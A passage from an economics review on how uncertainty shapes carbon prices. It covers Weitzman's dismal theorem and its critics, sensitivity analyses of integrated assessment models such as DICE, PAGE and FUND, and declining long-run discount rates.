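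His "dismal theorem" concerns what happens when people have to learn the width of a distribution from limited data. Let *C* be consumption about two centuries from now, relative to today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm. With the usual utility function, an extra unit of future consumption has a value of *C*^(−*η*), or *e*^(−*ηY*), which is very large if people are very poor. The argument then has four steps:

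1. Suppose *Y* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and a known standard deviation *s*. The expected value of the extra unit is *e*^(−*ηm* + *η*²*s*²/2), which is finite. Economists use this formula routinely.
2. Now suppose nobody knows *s*. People start with a prior belief that gives a value *s* a weight of *s*^(−*k*), and they update it using *n* observations. However many observations they have, they can't completely rule out a large *s*.
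3. Their forecast of *Y* is an average of normal curves with different widths. The wide curves dominate far from the centre, so the result is a fat-tailed Student-*t* distribution. Its density far out in the tail is proportional to |*Y*|^(−(*n*+*k*)).
4. To find the expected value, multiply that density by *e*^(*η*|*Y*|) and add up over all outcomes. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite.

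Weitzman proved that this holds for many other starting distributions and for any utility function in which people remain risk-averse as consumption approaches zero. More data do not remove the infinity, because *n* is always finite.

The infinity comes from a very remote part of the distribution. If *η* is 2 and *n* + *k* is 20, the product in the last step shrinks until consumption has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its present level, and then starts to grow. The product is enormous when *Y* is −50, but at that point a world that now consumes $100 trillion a year would be consuming about two millionths of a cent a year.

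Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption. He derived it from *λ*, the rate at which a society would give up consumption to reduce the chance of its own destruction. For an individual's life, the corresponding value is roughly 100 times yearly consumption. The floor is

*C*min = [1 + (*η* − 1)*λ*]^(−1/(*η*−1))

If *η* is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when *λ* is 100 and about 0.1% when *λ* is 1,000. The expected value is finite for any finite *λ*. Formally, the theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as *λ* does.

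The choice of *λ* makes a large difference even at less extreme values. Weitzman calculated that with a *λ* of 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. By the same method, a *λ* of 100 gives 33%. Economists could not reliably learn the value of a civilisation from any market or survey.

Weitzman concluded from the theorem that a cost-benefit estimate may depend mainly on how the modeller treats the extreme tail, including where the modeller cuts it off. The theorem doesn't establish that a climate catastrophe is likely, or that societies should spend everything they have to prevent one, and Weitzman himself rejected the second interpretation.

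### Bounded losses and a finite value of survival

Nordhaus published his first response in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) and developed it in the 2010 draft. He objects mainly to the utility function. If it makes zero consumption infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it will hit is 10^(−20). Societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he treats extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

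He also argued that sensitivity has an upper limit. Ice cores show CO2 and temperature rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases CO2, so this correlation should overstate sensitivity. From this he derived an upper bound of about 11°C and suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12°C. A bound on sensitivity removes the infinity if the damage from a given amount of warming is also bounded.

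Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's theorem contains no policy choice. If no available policy changes the worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect which policy is best, even if they make the expected loss infinite.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. In data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of ten-year periods. He fitted a Pareto curve to the declines and found an exponent of about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for the very largest. He calculated that an exponent of 3 would make the expected value infinite only if *η* were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

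That threshold seems too high by 1. If the chance of consumption falling below *c* is proportional to *c*³, its density is proportional to *c*², and the expected value is infinite once *η* reaches 3. For the very largest declines, the threshold would then be about 2.4, not far above the *η* of 2 in DICE-2007. History is also only a partial test, because a collapsing country can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible after a global collapse.

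In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck also considers unbounded marginal utility unreasonable. If marginal utility is bounded, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail. He adds that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify spending more on emission cuts than a fat-tailed one, because the fat-tailed distribution can put less probability on moderately bad outcomes. Those outcomes count for more once the worst ones no longer have unlimited weight.

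Timing also reduces the weight of extreme outcomes. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman stress that the ocean warms slowly and that very high climate sensitivities take especially long to have their full effect. The most extreme temperatures would therefore arrive late, when damages are discounted most heavily and societies have had longer to respond.

Weitzman accepted that the infinity could be removed in many ways, but replied that each leaves a large number whose size depends on the method. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own models used the utility function Nordhaus was criticizing. He answered the argument for waiting to learn more by noting that about 35% of any CO2 added to the air is still there after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so if we discovered late that climate sensitivity was high, we might have little time to act.

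The critics are right that an infinite result can't guide policy. But the jump from 33% to 83% of consumption doesn't depend on an infinite result, and it supports Weitzman's narrower claim that the answer is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, tested the argument in PAGE, using fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs and capping lost consumption at 99%. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reproduces the results. With pure time preference of 0.1% and an *η* of 1, the mean carbon price with no climate policy is $445 per tonne of CO2, and 90% of the draws fall between $21 and $1,862. Raising pure time preference to 1.5% and *η* to 3 lowers the mean only to $346, whereas doubling the near-term discount rate in GIVE from 1.5% to 3% cut the price by three quarters. The fall in PAGE is probably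 small because a higher *η* also gives disasters more weight. The same change has a larger effect if greenhouse gases stabilise at 550 parts per million, lowering the mean from $378 to $224.

Both economists thought the reasoning might apply beyond climate. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable threats, along with pandemics and asteroids, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman considered climate change the most serious, though he admitted this was perhaps little more than intuition.

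### Two uncertain inputs in DICE

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, tested which assumptions would lead DICE-2007 to project a catastrophe. They drew climate sensitivity from a skewed distribution with a median of about 3°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 10°C. They drew the damage exponent, normally fixed at 2, from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a mode of 2 and a maximum of 5.

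The random draws hardly changed the average results. The best policy eliminates emissions after 200 years in the standard version of DICE-2007, and after an average of 180 years across the draws. That average was almost the same with 1,000 draws as with 500,000. If the expected loss were infinite, the average should keep worsening as more draws reach further into the tail. This doesn't happen in DICE because its damage formula keeps losses below 100% of output and the worst combinations are rare.

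Those rare combinations are nevertheless disastrous. The formula is

loss = *aT*^*N* / (1 + *aT*^*N*)

where *a* is 0.002838, *T* is warming and *N* is the exponent. The table applies it to the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. The last row uses a smaller *a*, chosen so that the loss at 2.5°C is the same as in standard DICE.

| Damage function | Sensitivity of 3°C | Sensitivity of 10°C |
|---|---|---|
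| Exponent of 2 | 2.5% of output | 22% |
| Exponent of 4, same *a* | 19% | 97% |
| Exponent of 4, same loss at 2.5°C | 3.5% | 82% |

Ackerman and colleagues found that with an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption per person never fell below its starting level, even at a sensitivity of 10°C. With an exponent of 4 or 5 and high sensitivity, consumption collapsed, and the best policy eliminated emissions within 30 years, compared with more than a century at the same sensitivity and an exponent of 2.

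They kept *a* fixed, so a higher exponent also raised the damage from moderate warming. An exponent of 4 gives a 10% loss at 2.5°C, where Nordhaus had estimated less than 2%. Part of the effect they attribute to the exponent therefore comes from larger losses at moderate warming. The last row of the table removes that part, but the steeper curve and high sensitivity still interact. The steeper curve alone adds one percentage point, high sensitivity alone adds about 20, and the two together add almost 80.

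A good deal of research supports the distribution for sensitivity, but Ackerman and colleagues call their own distribution for the exponent "arbitrary" and "fact-free". They use the worst cases to test what the model can produce, and make no claim about how likely those cases are.

### From temperature to damage

The narrower range for climate sensitivity has probably had little effect on official carbon prices. The distribution in FaIR has a much shorter upper tail than the one US agencies used from 2010, but its mean is only 0.3°C lower. Judging by the 2010 results for DICE, that difference would lower a price of about $36 per tonne of CO2 by only a few dollars. Other revisions have added far more than that to the official price.

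Narrowing the range of climate sensitivity can raise the central estimate of warming while reducing the chance of extreme warming. Frank reproduces estimates by Gernot Wagner and Weitzman for greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of CO2, which give median warming of 3.4°C and an 11% chance of more than 6°C. That concentration is 1.32 doublings of the pre-industrial level, so 6°C of warming requires a sensitivity of about 4.5°C per doubling. The range from Sherwood and colleagues puts the chance of exceeding that at a little over 5%. But with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C for sensitivity, the central projection of warming rises to about 4°C.

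Uncertainty about damage has not narrowed as much. At 6°C of warming, the loss is 12.5% of output in DICE-2023 and 50% on Weitzman's steeper curve. An 11% chance of the smaller loss adds 1.4 percentage points to the expected loss, while a 5.5% chance of the larger one adds 2.8. Switching to the steeper curve therefore doubles the contribution of 6°C warming to the expected loss, even when its probability is halved.

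Tipping points can also cause extreme losses even if climate sensitivity is not extreme. In PAGE09, the most likely threshold for a discontinuity is 3°C, well within the warming that a mid-range sensitivity would produce. Cai reports that five interacting tipping points raised the initial carbon price nearly eightfold in one version of DSICE, whereas Nordhaus found that the Greenland ice sheet on its own added little. How much extreme outcomes matter now depends in large part on how tipping points interact and how much damage they would do, and there is much less evidence on either than on climate sensitivity.

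## Which uncertain inputs drive the spread of results

Thousands of random draws of a model's inputs show how widely its carbon price could vary, but not which inputs cause the variation. Modellers attribute the spread to individual inputs partly to find out where more research could narrow it. They have three main ways of doing this, which can rank the same inputs differently.

### Three ways to attribute the spread

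Suppose a carbon price is $10 times a climate factor times a damage factor, and each factor is equally likely to be 1 or 3, independently of the other. The four equally likely combinations give prices of $10, $30, $30 and $90. Their mean is $40, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 900.

The simplest method is to change one input at a time. Raising the climate factor from 1 to 3 adds $20 if the damage factor is 1 but $60 if it is 3, so the measured effect of one input depends on the values chosen for the others. Which input has the largest effect can also depend on the size of the change. Nordhaus tested eight inputs of DICE-2007 this way, and *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) reproduces his results. Before any input was changed, the price for 2005 was $28 per tonne of carbon (about $8 per tonne of CO2). Raising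 climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increased the price to $38, and raising productivity growth by one standard deviation increased it to $36. At two standard deviations, productivity growth had the larger effect ($48 against $46), but at three, climate sensitivity did again.

Regression fits a straight-line formula to all the Monte Carlo draws. Each coefficient estimates how much the result changes, on average, when one input rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. In the example, each factor has a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of $20. The formula predicts prices of $0, $40, $40 and $80, each wrong by $10, because a straight line cannot represent two factors that multiply. It also misses curves, so an input that does harm at both ends of its range could have a coefficient of zero.

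A single coefficient also hides how the effect differs between low and high carbon prices. *Meta-emulation* (2025) analyses published carbon prices and finds that raising the rate of pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the median price by $66 per tonne of carbon ($18 per tonne of CO2). The reduction is $11 ($3) at the 5th percentile and $329 ($90) at the 95th.

Variance shares, also called Sobol indices, can include interactions. If *Y* is the result and *X* is one input, the first-order share measures what *X* contributes by itself:

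first-order share = Var[E(*Y* | *X*)] / Var(*Y*)

Here E(*Y* | *X*) is the average result for a given value of *X*. In the example, the average price is $20 when the climate factor is 1 and $60 when it is 3. The variance of these two averages is 400, so the first-order share is 400/900, or 44%. The damage factor has the same share, and the remaining 11% comes from their interaction. The total share adds an input's interactions to its own effect:

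total share = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*)] / Var(*Y*)

The total share of an input *X* is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every input except *X* were known. It is 56% for each of the two factors. The total shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

Interactions can be much larger than this. In *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), the carbon intensity of one technology accounts for 24% of the variance in cumulative emissions by itself and 53% when its interactions with other inputs are included.

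Variance shares don't show whether an input raises or lowers the result. They are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, and a few extreme draws can dominate them. They also depend on the assumed distributions, since widening an input's range normally raises its share. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) examines how much the shares change when those distributions do.

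### PAGE09's ranking

Hope used regression to rank the inputs of PAGE09. The table shows how much the carbon price per tonne of CO2 changes when each of the eight most influential inputs rises by one standard deviation.

| Input | One standard deviation | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 0.4°C | +$67 |
| Pure time preference | 0.4 percentage points | −$40 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 0.3 | −$31 |
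| Response time of the climate | 11 years | +$26 |
| Random number that triggers a discontinuity | 0.28 | −$18 |
| Indirect effect of sulphate pollution | 0.16 watts per square metre | +$17 |
| Exponent for non-economic damage | 0.3 | +$16 |
| Size of non-economic damage | 0.2% of output | +$13 |

The transient climate response is the warming reached by the time CO2 has doubled, before the oceans have fully warmed. A longer response time raises the price, even though it delays damage, because if the transient response stays the same, a slower climate has more warming still to come and so a higher long-run sensitivity. A higher random number lowers the price because it makes a discontinuity less likely.

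The inputs in second and third place are partly ethical choices, which better climate science cannot settle.

The ranked inputs explain little of the total spread. If the inputs are independent, the share of variance that the regression attributes to each one is the square of its effect divided by the total variance. PAGE09's standard deviation is $270, so the transient climate response accounts for about 6% of the variance, and all eight inputs together for about 12%. Fifty more inputs as strong as the eighth would add only another 12%. Much of the rest probably comes from the rare draws in which extra CO2 makes a discontinuity happen earlier, which a linear regression captures poorly.

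Hope's own results also show that estimates from a linear regression can be inaccurate. From the regression, he inferred that the Stern Review's discounting would raise the mean price to just over $220, but the full model gives $291.

The ranking omits adaptation because PAGE09 treats it as a policy choice with a fixed value. But removing all adaptation raises the mean price to $127, and using the Stern Review's more optimistic assumptions about adaptation lowers it to $83.

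### Six models and three inputs

A ranking from one model cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model. To address this, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues ran six models with the same uncertainty about population growth, productivity growth (measured as growth in output per person) and climate sensitivity in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018). They also wanted to include uncertainty about technology, but found no measure that suited every model. They left out uncertainty about damage because only DICE, FUND and WITCH calculate damage.

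Large models are too slow for a million runs, so the team worked in two steps. First, each modelling group ran its model on a grid of five values for each input, or 125 combinations. The grid went up to 1 percentage point a year above and below the model's usual growth rates, and up to 3°C above and below its usual climate sensitivity. The team then fitted a formula to each model's results:

*Y* = *α* + Σ *β*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ *γ*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ

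The *u* terms are the three inputs, and the second sum covers their squares and the products of each pair. This curved surface reproduced more than 99.5% of the variation in temperature across the grid.

In the second step, the team drew the inputs a million times from common distributions and put the draws into the fitted formulas. The standard deviation was 0.22 percentage points for yearly population growth, based on demographic projections, and 1.12 points for productivity growth, based on 13 complete responses to a survey of economists. The distribution for climate sensitivity came from a 2012 study that combined several kinds of evidence.

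The table shows medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. Carbon prices are in 2005 dollars per tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020. They are low partly because the models' discount rates average about 4.5% up to 2050.

| Model | Structure | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Growth model, one world region | 3.75 (2.32–5.89) | $18 ($5–51) |
| FUND | Outside growth scenarios, detailed damage | 3.63 (2.62–5.12) | $2 ($0.4–7) |
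| GCAM | Energy and farm markets | 3.85 (2.43–5.76) | – |
| IGSM | Many-sector economy, detailed climate model | 3.58 (2.30–4.97) | – |
| MERGE | Growth model with detailed energy system | 4.19 (2.90–6.15) | – |
| WITCH | Growth model with detailed energy system | 3.72 (2.62–5.00) | $15 ($9–24) |

The temperature range within any one model is much wider than the gaps between the models' medians. But carbon prices differ so much between some models that the 95th percentile in FUND is below the 5th percentile in WITCH.

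Gillingham and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the models' means by the total standard deviation. The ratio is 0.26 for temperature, 0.45 for damage and 0.80 for the carbon price. The second column below shows the squares of these ratios, which are shares of variance. To compare the inputs, they widened each input's distribution by half and recorded how much the spread of results grew. The last three columns give the percentage increase in a result's standard deviation for each 1% increase in an input's.

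| Result | Variance from model differences | Productivity growth | Climate sensitivity | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output in 2100 | 2% | 1.44 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| CO2 emissions in 2100 | 14% | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Temperature in 2100 | 7% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Damage in 2100 | 20% | 1.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Carbon price in 2020 | 64% | – | – | – |

Parameter uncertainty outweighs the differences between models for everything except the carbon price. Of the three inputs, productivity growth matters most even for temperature, and it matters far more than the others for damage. The published comparison doesn't give figures for each input's effect on the carbon price, but Gillingham and colleagues describe the price as moderately sensitive to uncertainty about climate sensitivity, and say their results in general are extremely sensitive to productivity.

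Compounding explains most of this. Raising productivity growth by one standard deviation makes people about 2.7 times as rich after 90 years, whereas raising population growth by one standard deviation adds only about 22% to the population. A richer world emits more CO2 and has more output to lose.

The fitted formulas are less reliable for damage than for other results. In a check against a million runs of the full FUND model, the error in the standard deviation averaged 1.2% for most results but was 44% for damage. The grid also reached only the 83rd percentile of productivity growth, so results for faster growth are extrapolated. In DICE, the formula overestimated warming at those growth rates because it didn't account for fossil fuels running out.

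### Why the ranking changes

*Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) finds that productivity accounts for almost all the variance in output, while the carbon price in 2020 depends mainly on how strongly temperature responds to emissions and how much damage warming does. Productivity growth matters less to the carbon price than to total damage, partly because faster growth also raises the discount rate.

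The ranking also depends on policy. Chiani, Borgonovo and Tavoni (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs*, find that when a model's policy balances costs and benefits, the main sources of uncertainty are the emission intensity of the economy and the cost of cutting emissions. When policy in the same model must keep warming below 2°C, the main source is climate sensitivity, probably because it determines how much CO2 the world can still emit. By contrast, carbon intensity accounts for less than 1% of the variance in every result in *Solving stochastic climate-economy models*.

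The rate of pure time preference, an ethical choice, can change which scientific inputs matter most. Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon*, used regression to rank the inputs to the FUND model. At a rate of 1%, the most important input was how steeply demand for air conditioning rises with warming, followed by climate sensitivity. Migration from small island states to sub-Saharan Africa ranked fifth. At 3%, migration fell to 47th, because the sea rises slowly and most of that harm comes late. The benefit of extra CO2 to crops in Southeast Asia, which comes early, rose from 145th to second.

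Fixing an input removes its own effect and its interactions with other inputs. In the opening example, fixing the damage factor at 1 reduces the variance from 900 to 100, and the climate factor explains all of the variance that remains.

Anderson and colleagues tested the effect of such choices in DICE-2007. They first varied only the eight inputs that Nordhaus had selected. The damage coefficient, climate sensitivity and productivity growth had the most influence on the carbon price, and interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42% of its variance. They then varied all 51 inputs by up to 10% in either direction. The exponent on capital in the production function now had the most influence, followed by the damage exponent. They had held both fixed in the first test. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs had the most influence on any of the five results they examined.

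That doesn't mean Nordhaus chose badly. The wider test's 10% band lets climate sensitivity vary only from 2.7°C to 3.3°C, much less than the evidence allows, and gives the same relative range to inputs that economists can measure far better. The test therefore measures how strongly DICE responds to each input more than how uncertain each input is. It is useful as a first screening, before researchers estimate realistic ranges.

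### Whether the models are too alike

The finding that parameters matter more than models depends on the six models differing as much as the plausible theories do, and they may not. Gillingham and colleagues note that the models' central projections are very similar, probably because modellers have compared their results for years and revised them. Many of the models also use the same population projections, and DICE and WITCH have similar damage functions.

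A mistake that all the models share adds nothing to the spread between them. Cai describes how Doris Folini and colleagues compared the climate equations of DICE-2016 with large climate models and found the equations miscalibrated. Most economic models shared an excessive delay in warming, which comparing them with one another would not have revealed. In the 2015 draft of *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues accept that existing models probably understate structural uncertainty. They found no fat tails in their results, but warned that the models might lack important discontinuities.

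The method also counts some structural differences as parameter uncertainty, because it measures structure only by the gaps between the models' means. For example, climate sensitivity affects warming in 2100 about two and a half times as strongly in some models as in others. *An input output sensitivity analysis* (Tang and Pianosi, 2024) finds that three large models used for financial scenarios still differ on technology costs and carbon removal when they have the same policy, temperature target, and social and economic inputs.

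The objection is weaker for temperature than for damage. For temperature, the standard deviation is 0.26°C between models and about 0.91°C from parameters, so the models would have to differ 3.5 times as much before model structure contributed as much to the spread as parameters do. The six models are also not all similar, since they include market models and a detailed climate model as well as growth models. For damage, the models would have to differ only twice as much, and the evidence comes from only three models. But the study also understates parameter uncertainty, because it held each model's damage function fixed.

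Differences between models already account for most of the variance in the carbon price, so greater structural uncertainty would only strengthen that result. That share of the variance leaves out larger changes to the equations, such as one that Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz tested, in which warming slows economic growth.

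## How uncertain growth lowers long-run discount rates

Productivity growth had the largest effect on damage estimates in the six-model comparison, and it also affects the carbon price through the discount rate. The Ramsey rule discounts future losses mainly because people will probably be richer, but nobody knows how much richer. This uncertainty lowers the proper discount rate for the distant future, unless the damage tends to be largest when people are richest.

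### The precautionary term

Suppose future consumption will be either 20% above or 20% below today's level, with equal probability, and the elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) is 2. An extra dollar in the future is then worth 1/1.2² = 0.69 times as much as a dollar today in the good case, and 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as much in the bad one. The average is 1.13, even though expected consumption equals today's level. Uncertainty therefore gives people a reason to save more, and economists call this extra saving precautionary saving.

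To turn this into a discount rate, suppose the yearly growth of log consumption follows a normal distribution with mean *g* and standard deviation *σ*, and each year's shock is independent of the others. After *t* years, log consumption has risen by *gt* on average, with a variance of *σ*²*t*. The expected value of an extra dollar at that date is then *e*^(−*ηgt* + ½*η*²*σ*²*t*), by the same formula that Weitzman used in the first step of his dismal theorem. Multiplying by *e*^(−*ρt*) for pure time preference gives the discount factor, and the rate is

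*r* = *ρ* + *ηg* − ½*η*²*σ*²

The last part of the formula is the precautionary term, and economists call the whole formula the extended Ramsey rule. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, apply it to US data for 1889–1978, when growth averaged 1.8% a year with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. If *ρ* is zero and *η* is 2, the ordinary Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 3.6%, and the precautionary term lowers it by 0.26 points to 3.34%. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, sets *η* to 2 and sets *ρ*, average growth and the standard deviation of growth each to 2%. The precautionary term then lowers the rate only from 6% to 5.9%.

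Rare disasters have a larger effect. Arrow and colleagues cite estimates of a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys 30–40% of consumption. They multiply *η*, which is 2 here, by the chance and the loss, which lowers the discount rate by 1.2–1.6 percentage points. This approximation understates the effect of large losses. Under it, a dollar is worth 60% more after a 30% loss, but the exact increase is 104% (1/0.7² = 2.04). The exact reduction in the rate is about 2.1 points for a 30% loss and 3.6 points for a 40% loss.

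### Independent shocks and lasting ones

Each of these corrections is the same at every horizon. When shocks are independent, good and bad years partly cancel, so the variance of log consumption grows only in proportion to time and the correction per year stays constant.

Errors about the trend do not cancel. If trend growth turns out to be one percentage point lower than expected, the shortfall accumulates every year. Let *s* be the standard deviation of people's beliefs about the trend. This uncertainty adds *s*²*t*² to the variance, and the rate becomes

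*r*(*t*) = *ρ* + *ηg* − ½*η*²*σ*² − ½*η*²*s*²*t*

This rate falls steadily as the horizon lengthens. DICE-2023 includes the same final term in its adjusted rate. Over a long enough horizon the formula gives a negative rate, because a normal distribution allows even a steeply falling trend. If the trend has a lower limit, the rate levels off instead.

Arrow and colleagues describe an example by Christian Gollier in which trend growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The table uses his values for the other inputs: a *ρ* of zero, an *η* of 2 and yearly shocks of 3.6 points.

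| Horizon | Trend known to be 2% | Trend of 1% or 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.74% | 3.72% |
| 50 years | 3.74% | 2.87% |
| 100 years | 3.74% | 2.42% |
| 200 years | 3.74% | 2.09% |
| 300 years | 3.74% | 1.97% |

Shocks that fade gradually have an intermediate effect. If 30% of each year's deviation from the trend carries over to the next year, the precautionary term rises from 0.26 to about 0.53 points and then levels off. US growth data suggest that the discount rate declines fairly slowly in this way. In one model, where the economy switches at random between two growth regimes, it falls from 4.3% to 3.4% over a century. But Weitzman argued that such data understate the uncertainty, because investors behave as if future growth were much less predictable than past growth.

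### Averaging discount factors

In 1998 Weitzman reached a declining rate by a shorter route, without modelling growth. Suppose the right discount rate is a constant, but nobody knows which constant. He argued that economists should average the discount factors, *e*^(−*rt*), and not the rates. If *p* is the probability of each possible rate *r*, the single rate that gives the same present value is

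*R*(*t*) = −(1/*t*) ln Σ *p* *e*^(−*rt*)

In the standard example, the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, an average of 4%. The table shows the present value of $1,000 received in the future.

| Years until payment | At 4% | At 1% or 7%, averaged | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $135 | $318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | $18 | $184 | 1.69% |
| 200 | $0.34 | $68 | 1.35% |

If the $1,000 arrives in a century, it is worth $368 today at 1% and only 91 cents at 7%, so almost all of the average present value comes from the lower rate. As the horizon lengthens, the single discount rate that gives the same average approaches 1%, the lowest possible rate.

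The equivalent rate covers the whole period from now until the payment. Economists also use a forward rate, which discounts from one future year to the year before it. In this example, the forward rate has fallen to about 1% by year 100, while the equivalent rate is still 1.69%.

The decline depends on the true rate being permanent. If the rate were instead drawn at random each year, either 1% or 7%, high and low years would offset each other, and the equivalent rate would be 3.96% at every horizon. The same averaging applies to an unknown but constant hazard rate, the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

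### The Gollier–Weitzman puzzle

In 2004, Gollier showed that an apparently equivalent calculation gives the opposite result. He compounded today's cost into the future instead of discounting a future benefit to the present. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%. The average is $550, which is equivalent to a rate of 6.31%. Over 200 years the equivalent rate is 6.65%, and it keeps rising towards 7% over longer periods.

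The two methods can therefore disagree about the same project. Suppose it costs $1 now and pays $100 in a century. The benefit is worth $18 today by Weitzman's method, so the project passes easily. It fails by Gollier's method, because the dollar would grow to $550 on average if invested elsewhere.

Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both methods had averaged dollars without accounting for how much a dollar would be worth to people in each case. If people plan their savings well, they save until one more dollar today is worth as much to them as the *e*^(*rt*) dollars it would become by year *t*. Both methods therefore give the same rate once each case is weighted by the value of a dollar in it.

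With an *η* of 1, after a century people in the 7% world are about 400 times as rich as people in the 1% world, so a dollar is worth only 1/400 as much to them. Giving the $1,097 that much less weight lowers Gollier's rate from 6.31% to 1.69%, which is exactly Weitzman's figure. If *η* is higher, people who learn that returns will be high also consume more today, so a present dollar is worth less to them, and this shifts still more weight to the low rate.

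The result holds in a simple model where people learn the true rate just after choosing the project, and that rate then lasts forever. Gollier and Weitzman conclude that whenever uncertainty about the rate has a permanent part, the long-run rate should decline towards its lowest possible value. How fast it declines in practice depends on how long changes in interest rates last.

### Two centuries of interest rates

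Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, measured this persistence in the yields of long-term US government bonds from 1798 to 1999. They estimated a mean-reverting model, in which interest rates drift back towards a long-run average, and a random-walk model, in which every shock is permanent. They then simulated 100,000 future paths with each model, starting from an interest rate of 4%, and averaged the discount factors.

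In the random-walk model, the forward rate falls to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. In the mean-reverting model, it stays above 3% for 200 years and takes 400 years to reach 1%. The table shows what $100 received in the future is worth today.

| Years until payment | Constant 4% | Mean-reverting | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.98 | $2.61 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.04 | $0.10 | $1.54 |
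| 300 | less than $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.89 |

Applied to climate damage, the random walk almost doubles the present value, whereas the mean-reverting model adds only 14%.

The data barely distinguish between the two models. Newell and Pizer estimate that about 97.6% of a deviation in interest rates survives from one year to the next, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so they cannot rule out the 100% that a random walk requires. If the two models are considered equally likely before seeing the data, the data raise the probability of the random walk to only 59%.

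They prefer the random walk because it forecast past rates more reliably. A mean-reverting model fitted to data up to 1899 gives a 95% range that lies entirely above actual rates from the late 1930s. Missing these low rates is a serious failure here because low rates dominate the average.

Later studies used the same bond data with more flexible models. According to Arrow and colleagues, a constant 4% discount rate gives a carbon price of $10.70 per tonne of carbon ($2.92 per tonne of CO2). The random-walk model raises it to $19.50 ($5.31), and two later models raise it to $26.10 and $27.00 ($7.11 and $7.36). All these figures use the same old damage estimates, so the differences come entirely from discounting.

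### Uncertainty or disagreement among experts

Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate to use for climate projects, instead of using historical data. Their answers had a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. He treated this spread as uncertainty about the true rate and derived a schedule of forward rates: 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300 and zero after that.

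In a 2018 study, Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts on discounting. Cai reports that the experts' answers for the long-run discount rate had a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. For *η*, the median was 1 and the mean 1.35. The median and mean rates were well below the 4.5% that, according to Bauer et al., DICE-2023 uses for 2020.

Treating the Drupp answers as Weitzman treated his own survey gives an equivalent rate of about 1.5% over a century. Arrow and colleagues object to this use of surveys because experts differ partly in their ethical views about future generations. No future discovery will show which of those views was true, so that part of the spread in answers reflects disagreement rather than uncertainty.

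Even when the answers are forecasts, their spread may be the wrong measure of uncertainty. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argue that if forecasts are unbiased and independent, combining them cancels much of the error, so the relevant uncertainty is the standard error of the mean. For 2,000 answers with a standard deviation of 3 points, that is only about 0.07 points, and the discount rate would hardly decline. But economists read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the right figure probably lies between 0.07 and 3 points.

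### A discount rate for every draw

GIVE and the 2023 EPA estimate avoid the question of how to average experts' rates by linking the discount rate to growth. In each draw, the model generates a path for consumption per person, *C*(*t*), and multiplies the damage in year *t* by

*e*^(−*ρt*) × [*C*(*t*)/*C*(0)]^(−*η*)

The model adds up discounted damage within each draw, then averages across draws. Draws with slow growth have low discount rates, so they receive more weight in the average. The average discount rate therefore declines over time without a separate schedule of declining rates. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) argue that fixed scenarios with constant discounting miss part of this uncertainty.

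In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest choose *ρ* and *η* to meet two targets. The discounting rule must match a chosen near-term interest rate, such as 2%, and its long-run rates must decline about as fast as studies of historical interest rates suggest. A higher *η* makes the rate fall faster, because the precautionary term depends on *η*², so the second target helps identify *η*. *ρ* is then set to keep the near-term rate on target.

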